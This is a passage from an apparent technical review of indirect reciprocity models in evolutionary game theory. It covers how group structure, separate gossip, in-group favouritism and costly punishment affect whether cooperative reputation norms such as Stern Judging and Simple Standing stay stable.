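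Pacheco and colleagues' model also helps cooperation by letting a tribe with a high average payoff impose its norm directly on a poorer one. In Murase and Hilbe's model, no group defeats or replaces another. Instead, one person copies an outsider, and the new norm must then spread within the group through its members' own payoffs. Members of Pacheco and colleagues' tribes also cannot adopt private assessment rules, so no mutant can judge differently from their neighbours.

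Competition between groups can support cooperation even without reputation if it is strong enough. Cooney (2020), in *Assortment and Reciprocity Mechanisms for Promotion of Cooperation*, analysed groups containing both cooperators and defectors. Defectors always spread within a group, but groups with a higher average payoff spread at the expense of others. In the donation game, some cooperation can persist if

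λ > cθ/(b − c).

Here λ is the strength of competition between groups relative to competition within them, and θ describes how rare highly cooperative groups are at the start. If groups with every proportion of cooperators are equally common, θ is 1, so with b = 5 and c = 1 the threshold is 0.25. Unconditional cooperators can therefore survive when groups compete as wholes. They can't survive in Murase and Hilbe's model, because a cooperator who arrives in a group of defectors cannot convert it. L1 succeeds in that model because outsiders copy members of its prosperous groups and the copied norm can then take over a group of defectors from within.

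### Do people judge as L1 does?

A good donor who helps someone with a bad reputation stays good under L1 but becomes bad under Stern Judging. Murase and Hilbe propose this case as a natural test of which norm people follow.

Yamamoto, Suzuki and Umetani (2020), in *Justified defection is neither justified nor unjustified in indirect reciprocity*, had already tested how people judge someone who gives or refuses help, in three experiments in Japan with 200 participants each. In the first, a restaurant worker asks a colleague to take over a night shift, and the colleague agrees or refuses. The worker who asks is either reliable and well liked or someone who often skips shifts for selfish reasons. The second experiment concerned a neighbour who wanted advice, and the third used a giving game between anonymous players. Participants rated the donor, the person who could help, on three questions,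 for a total score between 3 and 15. The table shows the median ratings, calculated from the study's regression results.

| What the donor did | Night shift | Advice | Giving game |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helped a good recipient | 13 | 13 | 11 |
| Refused a good recipient | 6 | 6 | 8 |
| Helped a bad recipient | 12 | 12 | 11 |
| Refused a bad recipient | 9 | 9 | 9 |

Participants rated donors who had helped a bad recipient almost as highly as donors who had helped a good one, which is the opposite of what Stern Judging requires. The median rating for donors who had refused to help a bad recipient was 9, the middle of the scale. Most individual ratings were also close to the middle, so the median did not come from a split between people who approved and people who disapproved. Yamamoto and colleagues conclude that people withhold judgement in this case and leave the donor's reputation as it was.

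They compare this pattern with L1, under which refusing a bad recipient leaves the donor's reputation unchanged, whether it was good or bad. Under Simple Standing, the donor would be good in either case. But participants knew nothing about the donor's past, so the experiment couldn't show whether their verdict depended on it.

Yamamoto, Okada and Suzuki (2025) tested this directly in a follow-up, *Gradual reputation dynamics evolve and sustain cooperation in indirect reciprocity*. They collected 1,850 responses to 18 versions of such stories, in which the donor and the recipient each had a good reputation, a bad one or none. When donors refused to help a bad recipient, good donors kept their good reputation and bad donors stayed bad. Good donors also stayed good when they helped a bad recipient. These judgments match L1, and the one about helping contradicts Stern Judging.

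The participants were mostly Japanese adults, and Murase and Hilbe mention experiments with infants that seem to suggest the opposite. Both studies measured only how people judge others, not whom they would help. Every participant who read a given story received the same description of the recipient, so the ratings show how people judge a refusal when they know what the recipient is like. The studies didn't test how an observer would judge Alice for refusing Bob if the observer had never seen Bob do anything wrong.

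## What happens when people also deal with members of other groups?

In Murase and Hilbe's model, people play only with members of their own group, and only those members judge them. When people also help outsiders, dividing a population into groups can do harm as well as good. A good reputation benefits Alice if the people who judge her will later be her donors, but she can earn it deliberately only if she can predict their opinions. She can do this within a group that shares its opinions, but she may not be able to predict what outsiders will think of her.

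### Groups that gossip separately

Kessinger, Tarnita and Plotkin (2022), in *Evolution of social norms for moral judgment*, modelled a large population divided into K "gossip groups", in which everybody plays with everybody else regardless of group. Members of a group always agree about everyone, because they gossip quickly or follow the same institution. Each group forms its opinion of a person by judging one randomly chosen act, so two groups usually judge different acts. Assessment is therefore public within a group, but different groups form their opinions as independently as individuals do under solitary observation.

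Suppose all groups are equally large and follow the same norm. Let h_own be the chance that a group regards one of its own members as good, h_other the chance that it regards an outsider as good, and J the chance that two given groups both regard a random person as good. In the notation used earlier for solitary observation, Kessinger and colleagues' equations become

h_own = h R_P(good, good) + (1 − h) R_P(bad, bad)

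h_other = J R_P(good, good) + (h − J)[R_P(good, bad) + R_P(bad, good)] + (1 − 2h + J) R_P(bad, bad)

h = h_own/K + (1 − 1/K) h_other

J = (2/K) h_own h_other + (1 − 2/K) h_other².

The first equation has only two cases because Alice and an observer from her own group always hold the same view of Bob. The second also includes cases where Alice and the observer disagree. With one group, assessment is public. As K grows without limit, J approaches h² and the second equation becomes the one for solitary observation.

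The table shows the results of these equations when observers misjudge 2% of acts and 2% of intended help fails. "Stable for" gives the values of b/c at which neither a lone ALLC nor a lone ALLD mutant can invade.

| Number of groups | Stern Judging: help | Stern Judging: stable for | Simple Standing: help | Simple Standing: stable for |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94% | above 1.06 | 94% | above 1.06 |
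| 2 | 70% | above 1.69 | 91% | 1.10 to 2.2 |
| 3 | 64% | above 2.20 | 89% | 1.13 to 1.7 |
| 4 | 60% | above 2.75 | 88% | 1.15 to 1.6 |
| 8 | 55% | above 4.95 | 85% | 1.20 to 1.4 |
| Unlimited | 49% | none | 82% | none |

Under Stern Judging, adding a second group does most of the damage. Kessinger and colleagues used b/c = 2, at which a population can keep defectors out with two groups but not with three. At b/c = 5, it can do so with up to eight groups. With eight groups, the correlation between two random people's opinions has fallen to about 0.11, roughly the level at which Stern Judging became stable in the gossip model.

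People keep helping under Simple Standing, but ALLC can soon invade, and at b/c = 5 two groups are enough for this to happen. Kessinger and colleagues found that with many groups the population settles into a mixture of conditional cooperators and ALLC players, like the one that forms under solitary observation. In the last row, neither norm is stable at any b/c, as Murase and Hilbe's proof implies.

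### Keeping games inside the group

Kessinger and colleagues then let people favour their own group as partners. Two people from different groups play with probability ω, while two people from the same group always play. With equal groups, the share of a person's games that stay inside the group is

s = 1 / [1 + (K − 1)ω].

This preference concerns whom people meet. They still decide whether to help by looking at the recipient's reputation.

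The effect is easiest to see under Stern Judging with a very large number of groups. Other groups' views of Bob are then a coin toss to Alice, so helping him does her no good with them on average. She can predict only her own group, and its members are her donors in a share s of games. Helping someone her group regards as good therefore pays if

s × 0.94 × b > c,

where 0.94 allows for the two kinds of error. At b/c = 5, Alice has to play about 21% of her games inside her group, and at b/c = 2 about 53%. If enough games stay inside, the number of groups no longer matters.

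With few groups, the requirement is a little weaker. Kessinger and colleagues report that strong insularity can preserve cooperation under Stern Judging with up to five groups at b/c = 2. According to their equations, this would require pairs from different groups to play only about a quarter as often as pairs from the same group.

If ω is zero, people play only within their own group, and outsiders' opinions have no consequences. Each group is a small society with public assessment, so adding more groups does no harm. This is why models such as Murase and Hilbe's, or Pacheco and colleagues' model of tribes, can show the benefits of group structure without the harm. These models also use groups to limit whom people imitate or to let whole tribes compete. In the table above, people imitate anyone in the population, and the groups divide only information.

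Populations also tend to become more insular. Kessinger and colleagues found that a mutant who deals less with outsiders can always invade a less insular population, except under norms for which group membership makes no difference to payoffs. In their model, this trend stopped only when games with outsiders were more rewarding. They conclude that a society with many independent sources of moral judgement will become either uncooperative or tribal.

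### Why Stern Judging wins when people can change groups

Kessinger and colleagues also studied two groups with different norms. Everyone is a conditional cooperator, and people now copy the group membership of those who earn more. A person who switches takes on the new group's norm and all its opinions at once.

Write h₁₂ for the share of group 1's members whom group 2 regards as good, and define h₁₁, h₂₁ and h₂₂ in the same way. When the groups are equally large, group 1 grows if

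(b − c)(h₁₁ − h₂₂) + (b + c)(h₁₂ − h₂₁) > 0.

The first term compares how well each group does when its members play one another. The second compares how much help each group gets from the other. One-sided help counts for b + c because one group gains b while the other loses c.

When Stern Judging meets Simple Standing, both groups regard about 96% of their own members as good, so the first term is close to zero. But followers of Simple Standing regard 83% of the Stern Judging group as good, while followers of Stern Judging regard only 75% of the Simple Standing group as good. The stricter group therefore gives outsiders less help than it gets from them, and with b = 5 and c = 1 it earns nearly a quarter of a point more per person.

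If both groups follow the same norm, the larger one usually takes over, because its members agree with more of the people they meet. Stern Judging can take over when it starts with a minority of the population, but not when it starts with only a handful of followers. It beat nearly every norm Kessinger and colleagues tried, including most of the leading eight. The exceptions were Shunning at b/c = 2 and, when b was low, a third-order norm that differs only slightly from Stern Judging.

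These results depend on newcomers adopting their group's opinions. When people who switched norms kept forming private opinions, Stern Judging did badly, as it had in Murase and Hilbe's groups, and Simple Standing beat the other second-order norms.

In *Indirect Reciprocity with Environmental Feedback*, Jiang, Wang and colleagues (2026) added a shared resource to a model with the same kind of groups. Cooperation restores the resource, defection depletes it, and payoffs change with the amount left. Their model also makes opinions public within each group, and they too found that strict norms last better than lenient ones.

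### Neighbours and strangers

Murase and Hilbe's proof assumes that Alice won't meet Bob again. If she does, Bob himself can repay her, and he always knows what she did. In *A model of local and global reciprocity*, Kawakatsu, Murase and colleagues (2026) asked whether combining this kind of direct reciprocity with reputation could rescue Image Scoring, the simplest norm.

Each person belongs to a small neighbourhood of n people and also plays with a very large number of strangers. A share λ of games is local. In local games people play tit-for-tat, which here means helping a neighbour whose last local act was to help someone, and otherwise refusing. They help strangers who have a good reputation and refuse the rest. Reputations are public and depend on how people act towards both neighbours and strangers.

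ALLD and ALLC fail for opposite reasons. A defector's neighbours soon refuse everyone in the neighbourhood, so nobody there earns anything from local games. The neighbours can do better than the defector only through the good names they earn with strangers, which requires enough global games. If α is the chance of a wrong assessment and ε the chance that intended help fails, ALLD can't invade as long as

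λ < 1 − 1 / [(b/c)(1 − 2α)(1 − ε)].

An ALLC player, by contrast, nearly always helps its neighbour. The neighbour returns most of this help and gains a good reputation, so strangers help it too, but it refuses to help strangers with bad reputations. If there are enough local games, the neighbour earns more than the ALLC player.

For n = 2, where each person has a single neighbour, Kawakatsu and colleagues proved that some range of λ keeps both out whenever b/c exceeds 1/[(1 − 2α)(1 − ε)]. With both error rates at 10%, that is 1.39. Solving their equations gives these ranges:

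| b/c | Both error rates | Share of local games that keeps out ALLC and ALLD |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 10% | 42% to 54% |
| 5 | 10% | 55% to 72% |
| 5 | 2% | 73% to 79% |

Larger neighbourhoods make it harder to keep ALLC out, because a helpful mutant has less influence on each neighbour. When all games are local, b/c = 3 and the error rate is 10%, Kawakatsu and colleagues' condition guarantees that ALLC fails if n is below about 3.4. Neighbourhoods of three meet this condition, but keeping ALLC out then requires so many local games that ALLD can invade, so no value of λ keeps out both.

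One reason to be cautious about calling this a solution for cooperation is that people who play this strategy hardly cooperate. In the model, intended help sometimes fails but nobody helps by accident, so a single failure between two tit-for-tat players starts an endless series of refusals. The refusals also give both players bad reputations. At b/c = 3 and a 10% error rate, residents help in only 6% to 9% of games across the range in the table. With no local games, followers of Image Scoring would help in 32%.

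The other reason is the test of stability. Kawakatsu and colleagues assume that people imitate only their neighbours, so they compare a mutant with its neighbour rather than with the typical resident. If 48% of games are local in the same example, an ALLC mutant earns 1.42, its neighbour 1.49 and residents elsewhere 0.15. The strategy resists ALLC only because residents elsewhere can't copy the mutant. It isn't an ESS in the usual sense, and Kawakatsu and colleagues note that it need not even be a Nash equilibrium.

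### Forgiving a neighbour

Forgiveness removes most of the first problem. Kawakatsu and colleagues let people consider a neighbour's public reputation as well as the neighbour's last local act. Under the most forgiving strategy, a person refuses to help a neighbour only if both the reputation and the last act are bad. A good reputation can then end a series of refusals between neighbours, and helping locally can make up for an undeserved bad reputation.

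For n = 2, b/c = 3 and error rates of 1.25%, their equations imply that this strategy keeps out ALLC and ALLD when roughly 54% to 63% of games are local. People then help in about 95% of games, compared with about 1% under plain tit-for-tat. The second problem remains, because an ALLC mutant would still earn more than residents in other neighbourhoods, but the gap is now small.

Forgiving a neighbour's refusal usually raised cooperation more than forgiving a bad reputation. But at error rates of 20%, the most forgiving strategy could no longer keep out both mutants in neighbourhoods of two, because defectors too often gained a good reputation by mistake. It could still do so in neighbourhoods of three, where the two residents could keep helping each other. Forgiving refusals regardless of reputation was less effective, since it also rewarded defectors.

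The assumption of public reputations should matter little for plain tit-for-tat, because Image Scoring gives the same average reputations when each act has one observer. It could matter more for the forgiving strategies, because they depend on how often a neighbour's last local act and reputation are both bad. Kawakatsu and colleagues didn't test these strategies with independent opinions.

### In-group favouritism

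People often help members of their own group more readily than outsiders. Separate gossip within each group can produce this pattern even if nobody prefers their own group. In Kessinger and colleagues' model with two groups, followers of Stern Judging help 95% of insiders and 46% of outsiders, even though everyone applies the same rule to both groups. Under Simple Standing, the figures are 94% and 88%. Nakamura and Masuda (2012), in *Groupwise information sharing promotes ingroup favoritism in indirect reciprocity*, had already found that sharing reputations only within groups leads to favouritism, and that the effect is strong under Stern Judging.

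*Ingroup favoritism and intergroup cooperation under indirect reciprocity based on group reputation* (Masuda, 2012) models people who know the personal reputations of insiders but stereotype outsiders, judging all members of another group by a single group reputation. Both kinds of reputation are public. A norm has three parts: how a group judges members who deal with insiders, how it judges members who deal with outsiders, and how outsiders judge the group as a whole. A group can therefore apply a double standard, for example by condemning a member who refuses to help a good insider but approving of one who refuses to help an outsider from a good group.

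Masuda searched all 4,096 combinations of these parts with 16 action rules. Some norms made full cooperation stable and others made favouritism stable, but no norm did both. When people had to use the same standard for dealings with insiders and outsiders, only full cooperation was stable. In this model, favouritism depends on the double standard, and people can still help outsiders they know only by their group.

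### How one norm can create two camps

A population that starts with no groups can also split into them. *Group Formation through Indirect Reciprocity* (Oishi, Shimada and Ito, 2012) models such a population. Everyone follows Stern Judging, sees every act and judges it independently, and nobody makes mistakes. At the start, each person regards each other person as good with probability p.

Two observers agree about Alice exactly when they agreed about Bob, whether she helps him or refuses. Over many games, this sorts people into two camps, with shares p and 1 − p of the population. Members of each camp help one another and refuse to help anyone in the other. Of the 16 assessment rules Oishi and colleagues examined, only Stern Judging produced such camps.

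The camps give defectors an opening. Two random people belong to the same camp with probability p² + (1 − p)², so that is how often residents help. A defector who refuses a member of one camp gains the approval of the other, and so receives help with probability 2p(1 − p). Comparing the payoffs gives the condition for keeping defectors out:

b/c > ½[1/(2p − 1)² + 1].

If p is 0.9, b/c has to be above 1.28. If p is 0.6, the camps are nearly equal and b/c has to be above 13.

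These camps are permanent only because there are no errors. Errors would gradually break them up, leaving the uncorrelated opinions already described for Stern Judging. In Kessinger and colleagues' model, however, gossip within each group restores agreement after every error, so the division lasts.

### When local cooperation undermines global cooperation

So far, the trouble between groups has come from disagreement about who is good. But even people who know exactly what everyone did can reward cooperation at the wrong scale. In *Indirect reciprocity undermines indirect reciprocity destabilizing large-scale cooperation* (2024), Schnell and Muthukrishna model a population divided into equally large local groups. Each person can pay into a local fund that benefits only their group, pay into a global fund that benefits everyone, or keep their money. People then decide whether to help a random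 member of their own group, and can base this decision on what that person did before.

Suppose there are five groups, each contribution is worth 2 in total if it goes to a local fund and 3 if it goes to the global one, and everyone contributes to the global fund. Each person gets 3. If one group then switches to its local fund, its members get 2 from that fund and still receive 2.4 from the other groups' contributions, for a total of 4.4. They lose only the 0.6 they used to get back from their own group's contributions to the global fund. They also continue to help one another, so their reputations protect them. Once every group has switched, each person gets 2 instead of 3.

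If b_g and b_l are the total benefits of a global and a local contribution, global cooperation can resist such a switch only if

b_g > a × b_l.

In the example, a global contribution would have to be worth more than 10. The more groups there are, the harder this condition is to meet. Schnell and Muthukrishna compare the process to corruption and nepotism, in which people cooperate with friends and relatives at society's expense. They found the same general pattern under all of the leading eight.

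The result depends on who helps whom afterwards. Gross, Méder and colleagues (2024) objected in *Indirect reciprocity can foster large-scale cooperation* that people in the model receive help only from their own local group, which has no reason to reward contributions to outsiders. If people meet outsiders often enough, strategies that reward cooperation across groups can evolve. In an experiment with frequent contact between groups, outsiders gave more help to people who had contributed globally than to those who had contributed only to their own group.

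In *Reply to Gross et al* (2024), Schnell and Muthukrishna agreed that frequent contact favours global cooperation but doubted that it is realistic. In their model, local cooperators can invade once about a quarter of a person's helping games are with like-minded people. The two sides thus disagree mostly about how much people deal with outsiders. Gross and colleagues' argument also requires outsiders to know what a person has done. If groups form their opinions separately, as in Kessinger and colleagues' model, more contact makes cooperation harder to sustain.

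Local ties can also support cooperation on a larger scale. In *Think global, act local*, Hauser, Hendriks and colleagues (2016) had groups averaging 39 people contribute to a common fund. After each round, every participant played a prisoner's dilemma with two neighbours. Participants cooperated less with neighbours who had contributed little, and low contributors gave more to the fund after both neighbours refused to cooperate with them.

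## What does an option to punish add?

In the models so far, the worst a donor can do to somebody with a bad reputation is refuse to help. Costly punishment gives the donor a third option, which is to pay a cost α and make the recipient lose β. (Here β is a loss, not the strength of selection.)

Punishment raises the value of a good reputation. If donors only refuse to help recipients with a bad reputation, a good reputation is worth b. If donors punish them instead, a recipient with a good reputation gains b while one with a bad reputation loses β, so a good reputation is worth b + β. With b = 2 and β = 3, its value rises from 2 points to 5, and some people who would have risked a refusal will now behave well. But people who have a bad reputation by mistake also lose more, and the donors who punish them lose points too.

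### Stable norms that can leave everyone worse off

Ohtsuki, Iwasa and Nowak compared these effects under public reputations in *Indirect reciprocity provides only a narrow margin of efficiency for costly punishment* (2009). With three acts and two reputations for the recipient, a second-order assessment rule covers six cases, so there are 64 possible rules. They tested each one with all nine action rules. In their model, everyone adopts the same wrong verdict with probability μ. Accuracy is measured by q = 1 − 2μ, which is 1 when verdicts are always right and 0 when they are no better than a coin toss.

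Only two action rules can keep people helping good recipients. One refuses to help bad recipients and the other punishes them. With a suitable assessment rule, refusing is stable if

qb > c.

Punishing is stable if

q(b + β) > c and q(b + β) > α.

The first inequality makes it worthwhile to help good recipients, and the second makes it worthwhile to punish bad ones. The assessment rule must also count as bad any departure from the norm that requires a smaller sacrifice from the donor than the prescribed act. For example, if punishing requires a smaller sacrifice than helping, observers must think badly of anyone who punishes a good recipient. Otherwise donors could keep their good reputations with less sacrifice by punishing everybody.

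Since b + β is larger than b, punishment can keep a population cooperating at error rates that are too high for refusal to work. Whether the population gains from it is a separate question. For one turn in each role, people who follow a refusing norm earn at most (1 − μ)(b − c), while people who follow a punishing norm earn

(1 − μ)(b − c) − μ(α + β).

Defectors earn nothing when everyone defects, so a punishing norm is better than universal defection only if

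q > (α + β − b + c) / (α + β + b − c).

Ohtsuki and colleagues give an example with b = 2, c = 1, α = 0.5 and β = 2. Refusing is stable at error rates below 25%. Punishing remains stable up to 37.5%, but above about 28.6% the punishers earn less than they would if they all defected. Punishment is therefore the best stable option only between 25% and about 28.6%, where people earn at most 0.125 points, compared with 0.75 for a refusing population at an error rate just below 25%. If β rises to 2.5, this range disappears, because harsher punishment takes more from people who are misjudged than it adds through cooperation.

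A population can keep an inefficient norm for a long time, because each norm is stable once everybody follows it. Ohtsuki and colleagues also simulated two groups, one with a refusing norm and one with a punishing norm, and let members move to the other group if people there earned more. The more efficient norm took over quickly.

Experiments fit this picture only in part. According to *Reputation, a universal currency for human social interactions*, people punish much less when they can also build reputations, as expected if refusal is usually the cheaper sanction. But they still punish, mainly the worst free riders, and when given a choice they prefer having both punishment and reputation to having reputation alone. The combination also makes cooperation more efficient.

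### When defection can pass for help

Ohtsuki and colleagues assume that observers always know what the donor did, even if they sometimes judge it wrongly. Murase (2024), in *Costly punishment sustains indirect reciprocity under low defection detectability*, points out that defectors have a reason to hide what they do, while people who help want others to notice. He therefore adds a second kind of error. Observers recognize a defection with probability ξ and otherwise take it for help. They always recognize help and punishment, and reputations are still public.

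This makes defection more attractive. If Alice helps a good recipient, she gets a good name with probability 1 − μ. If she refuses, observers either see the refusal, which leaves her with a good name only by mistake, or think she helped. Her overall chance of a good name after refusing is q(1 − ξ) + μ. Helping therefore improves her chance by

(1 − μ) − [q(1 − ξ) + μ] = qξ.

If others respond to a bad name by refusing to help, she has a reason to help only if

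qξb > c.

If they respond by punishing, the condition is

qξ(b + β) > c.

Donors must also be willing to punish. The punishing norm that works most widely resembles Stern Judging, as observers approve of a donor who meets a bad recipient only if the donor punishes. A donor who does nothing gains nothing if observers mistake this for help, because they condemn helping bad recipients too. Punishing therefore improves the donor's chance of a good name by the full q, and the condition is

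q(b + β) > α.

Take b = 2, c = 1, α = 1.2 and β = 3, and suppose that observers detect 40% of defections and reach the wrong verdict 1% of the time, so ξ = 0.4 and q = 0.98. Then qξb is 0.784, which is less than c, and no refusing norm is stable. If everyone followed Simple Standing, they would earn 0.99, but a lone defector would keep a good name about 60% of the time and earn 1.20. With punishment, qξ(b + β) is 1.96 and q(b + β) is 4.9, so both conditions hold. The efficiency condition requires q to be above 0.62, which it is. People who follow the punishing norm earn

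0.99 × 1 − 0.01 × 4.2 = 0.948,

almost as much as they would if everyone simply helped everyone. A lone defector among them still gets away with most defections, but loses so much when caught that it ends up with about −0.04.

By the same equations, only punishment can sustain cooperation here when observers detect between about 20% and 51% of defections. Above 51%, refusing is enough and wastes less.

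Payoffs depend heavily on which kind of error observers make. Suppose that they detected every defection but reached the wrong verdict about 30% of the time. The product qξ would still be 0.392, and the punishing norm would still be stable. But people would earn −0.58, because three in ten would have a bad name at any moment and donors would punish all of them. Overlooking a defection gives nobody a bad name. Murase suggests that a society might even overlook some defections on purpose, by treating uncertain cases as good and punishing the clear ones severely.

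### Leaving the punishing to others

A weakness of punishment is that it lowers the punisher's own payoff, so each person would prefer somebody else to do it. The second-order free riders now include people who refuse to help bad recipients but don't punish them, as well as ALLC players.

With public reputations, the norm can solve this problem because observers treat a failure to punish as an offence. In the example with ξ = 0.4, a mutant who helps good recipients but only refuses bad ones gains 0.012 points per game as donor by never punishing, but loses 0.049 because its reputation is slightly worse. It earns 0.911 in total, compared with 0.948 for the residents and 0.901 for an ALLC mutant. The differences are small because only 1% of people have a bad reputation. In a small population, chance could easily outweigh them, as it does with a mixture of Simple Standing and ALLC.

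This solution requires observers to know that the person Alice failed to punish deserved punishment, which they do as long as everybody agrees about reputations.

### Unseen acts and unknown people

People often lack information altogether. In Kim and Murase (2025), *Incomplete Reputation Information and Punishment in Indirect Reciprocity*, reputations are public but based on information that is incomplete in one of two ways.

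In the first version, people see only some acts, and a donor's reputation stays the same if nobody saw what the donor did. This makes no difference to which norms are stable. If people see only a quarter of all acts, a good reputation lasts four times as long, so with b = 5 it is worth 20 points instead of 5. But each act is only a quarter as likely to affect the donor's reputation, so the expected gain from helping is still 5. Kim and Murase show that the two effects also cancel for third-order norms.

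This depends on people staying in the population long enough to recover from a bad reputation. It also depends on reputations being public, because people who form private opinions share less evidence when they see fewer acts.

In the second version, the recipient's reputation is available only with probability q_f. Otherwise the donor and all the observers regard the recipient as unknown. To reach full cooperation, people have to help unknown recipients as well as good ones. Alice's name therefore makes a difference only when others can find out what it is, and a refusing norm is stable only if

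q_f b > c.

With b = 2 and c = 1, reputations have to be available more than half the time. If donors punish recipients they know to be bad, the condition becomes

q_f(b + β) > c and q_f(b + β) > α.

With α = 1.2 and β = 3, having reputations available 24% of the time is then enough. When other errors are very rare, hardly anyone has a bad reputation and donors almost never punish, so people earn as much as under a refusing norm. Kim and Murase compare the rule to the legal principle that people are innocent until proven guilty.

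They then compare five sources of inaccuracy and conclude that punishment works well when the inaccuracy doesn't itself reduce cooperation. The table illustrates this with b = 2, c = 1, α = 1.2 and β = 3. In each row, accuracy is 40% in one respect and nearly perfect in all others. The payoffs are calculated from the models' definitions.

| What is 40% accurate | Is refusing stable? | What people earn under a punishing norm |
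|---|---|---|
| People see 40% of acts, and other acts leave reputations unchanged | yes | 1.0 |
| The recipient's reputation is available 40% of the time | no | 1.0 |
| Observers recognize 40% of defections and take the rest for help | no | 1.0 |
| Verdicts are right 40% of the time and random otherwise | no | −0.6 |
| Intended help succeeds 40% of the time | no | −1.3 |

Punishing norms are stable in all five cases. But in the last two, many people who meant well get a bad reputation, and punishing them lowers payoffs by more than cooperation raises them. Failed help does the most damage because the recipient gets nothing and the donor is then likely to be punished. In the second and third cases, the errors favour the person being judged, so the threat of punishment deters defectors, and donors seldom have to punish anyone.

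### How punishment might get started

Each of these norms benefits its followers only once it is common. A lone punisher in a population of defectors loses α each time it punishes, and nobody rewards it. Murase therefore regards the origin of punishing norms as an open question.

An option to punish may let people benefit from being known as punishers. *The evolution of punishment through reputation* shows analytically that punishing can leave the punisher better off overall if it makes others more likely to help them later. In a model by Ozaki and Ihara (2025), a third party gets a good reputation by punishing a donor who refused to help a good recipient.

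In *The emergence and selection of reputation systems that drive cooperative behaviour*, Schlaepfer (2018) used computer simulations to study how reputation systems develop. When the simulated people didn't cooperate at first, a reputation system based on punishment was likely to emerge first and drive the early growth of cooperation. Once cooperation was established, reputations for cooperating mainly sustained it. This suggests how punishment could help a population reach a norm that no longer needs much of it, which a comparison of stable norms doesn't show. The result requires enough people to record what others have done and pass it on, and passing on information also tends to make people's opinions more alike.

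### Punishers and defectors side by side

Punishment may also support a lasting mixture of strategies. *Integrated strong reciprocity enables productive punishment and protective defection* (Sasaki and Uchida, 2025) combines three rules in one strategy. A donor who received help in the previous round helps the next person, whatever that person's reputation. Biologists call this upstream reciprocity, or paying it forward. A donor who didn't receive help goes by the recipient's reputation, helping a good recipient and punishing a bad one.

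Reputations in this model are public and free of errors. Observers regard a person as good only if the person has followed all three rules, so they also have to know whether each donor received help in the previous round.

If z is the share of people who follow the combined strategy and everybody else defects, the followers' payoff minus the defectors' payoff is

−(b − c + β + α)z² + (b − 2c + β + 2α)z − α.

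With b = 3, c = 1, β = 1.5 and α = 0.5, this is positive when z is between about 0.18 and 0.70. Below 18%, the followers meet so many defectors that the payoff they lose by punishing drives the followers out. Above 70%, most followers have just received help and pass it on to anyone, including defectors, who then do better than the followers. A population that starts above 18% therefore settles at about 70% followers and 30% defectors.

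Without punishment, the share of people following the same strategy settles at 50%, and people earn 0.75 on average. With punishment they earn about 1.13, even after subtracting the losses to punishers and defectors. Weaker punishment can lower earnings instead. If β is only 0.5, the share of followers stays at 50% and average earnings fall to about 0.6.

Sasaki and Uchida argue that the remaining defectors protect the mixture from ALLC. Observers regard ALLC players as bad because they help defectors and never punish them. ALLC players are treated the same as defectors but lose c each time they help, so they always earn c less than defectors. Without defectors, observers would never see ALLC players do anything wrong, so ALLC players would earn as much as the followers and could drift in.

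Without the pay-it-forward rule, this protection fails. Defectors disappear once punishers are common, ALLC drifts in, and defectors eventually return and take over. Even a small cost of keeping track of reputations makes things worse, because ALLC players don't bear it and so earn more than the punishers. The mixture with defectors can survive such a cost, as long as it is below about 0.27 points per round in the example above.

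The result concerns a mixture of two strategies, so it doesn't show that any single norm is an ESS. It also assumes that everyone always agrees on who has followed a complicated rule. Sasaki and Uchida leave errors and private assessment for later work.

### Three acts and independent opinions

The conditions given by Ohtsuki and colleagues, by Murase, and by Kim and Murase all assume public reputations. Murase and Hilbe recommend studying models with a punishment option, but their own proof allows only help and refusal. Their argument can be extended to a third act. The extension below is a deduction from their model, and none of these papers tests it directly.

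Suppose that each act has one observer and that Alice is the only mutant in a large, well-mixed population. She helps some share of her recipients, refuses another share and punishes the rest. Charlie's opinion of Bob is independent of whatever made her choose, so each act A has a fixed chance of earning Charlie's approval:

G(A) = h R̃(good, A) + (1 − h) R̃(bad, A).

Let V be the value of a good name, which is b + β if the residents help good recipients and punish bad ones. Apart from a constant, Alice's payoff is then

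p(help) × [V G(help) − c] + p(refuse) × V G(refuse) + p(punish) × [V G(punish) − α].

The three shares add up to 1, so this is a weighted average of three fixed numbers. Alice does best by putting all the weight on the largest, so always helping, always refusing or always punishing is a best reply. Residents who help some people and punish others earn an average of two of the numbers. They can't beat the best unconditional mutant, and if they tie with it, the mutant can drift in.

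Populations of unconditional helpers or unconditional punishers aren't stable either. In both cases nobody responds to reputations, so V is zero and doing nothing is the best response. That leaves ALLD as the only possible ESS.

Murase and Hilbe's second argument also holds when players can punish. A mutant that helps, refuses and punishes at random, each as often as the residents do, looks like a resident to any observer whose opinions are independent. It therefore earns as much as the residents, however common it becomes. Like the original proof, these arguments cover only populations with at most two strategies, so they don't rule out a mixture like Sasaki and Uchida's.

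The table shows what punishment can and can't change when b = 5, c = 1, α = 1.2, β = 3 and the error rate is 0.02, with one observer per act. Under the strict punishing norm, observers approve only of helping people they regard as good and punishing people they regard as bad. Under the lenient one, they approve of any help and any punishment, and disapprove of doing nothing.

| Norm of the residents | Resident earns | Lone ALLC mutant | Lone ALLD mutant | Lone mutant who always punishes |
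|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple Standing, no punishment | 3.50 | 3.90 | 0.70 | n/a |
| Stern Judging, no punishment | 2.00 | 1.50 | 2.50 | n/a |
| Strict punishing norm | −0.10 | 0.00 | −2.84 | −0.20 |
| Lenient punishing norm | 3.836 | 3.840 | −2.84 | 3.64 |

Under Stern Judging, ALLD is the best reply. Under the strict punishing norm, which has similar rules for judging people, a defector does far worse than everyone else and ALLC becomes the best reply. Punishment therefore removes the advantage of defecting but doesn't make the punishing norm stable. It also leaves the population with low payoffs, because half of all opinions are bad, as under Stern Judging, and donors punish half of the people they meet. With public reputations, the same norm would be stable and people would earn 3.84.

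The lenient norm is more promising. Murase suggests that punishment may be especially useful when people form private opinions, because it could help them tell free riders from people who are sanctioning others for good reason. If Alice refuses to help Bob, an observer who thinks well of him can't tell whether she is being selfish. If she gives up 1.2 points to punish him, she clearly isn't doing it to save points. Observers who approve of any punishment don't have to agree about Bob to approve of Alice, and only 2% of opinions are bad.

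ALLC mutants still earn more than the residents, but only by 0.004 points, because they spend 1 point on each person they regard as bad, while the residents spend 1.2. With the usual imitation rule, a population of 100 and a selection strength of 1, an ALLC mutant would take over about once in 83 attempts, compared with once in 100 for a neutral mutant. Such a population might cooperate for a long time. But nothing brings the punishers back as their numbers fall, and a defector could invade once punishers made up less than about 13% of the population.

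The lenient norm also depends on players losing more payoff by punishing (α) than by helping (c). If α were below c, a mutant's best reply would be to punish everyone it met, because observers approve of all punishment and the mutant would keep its good name at the smallest loss.

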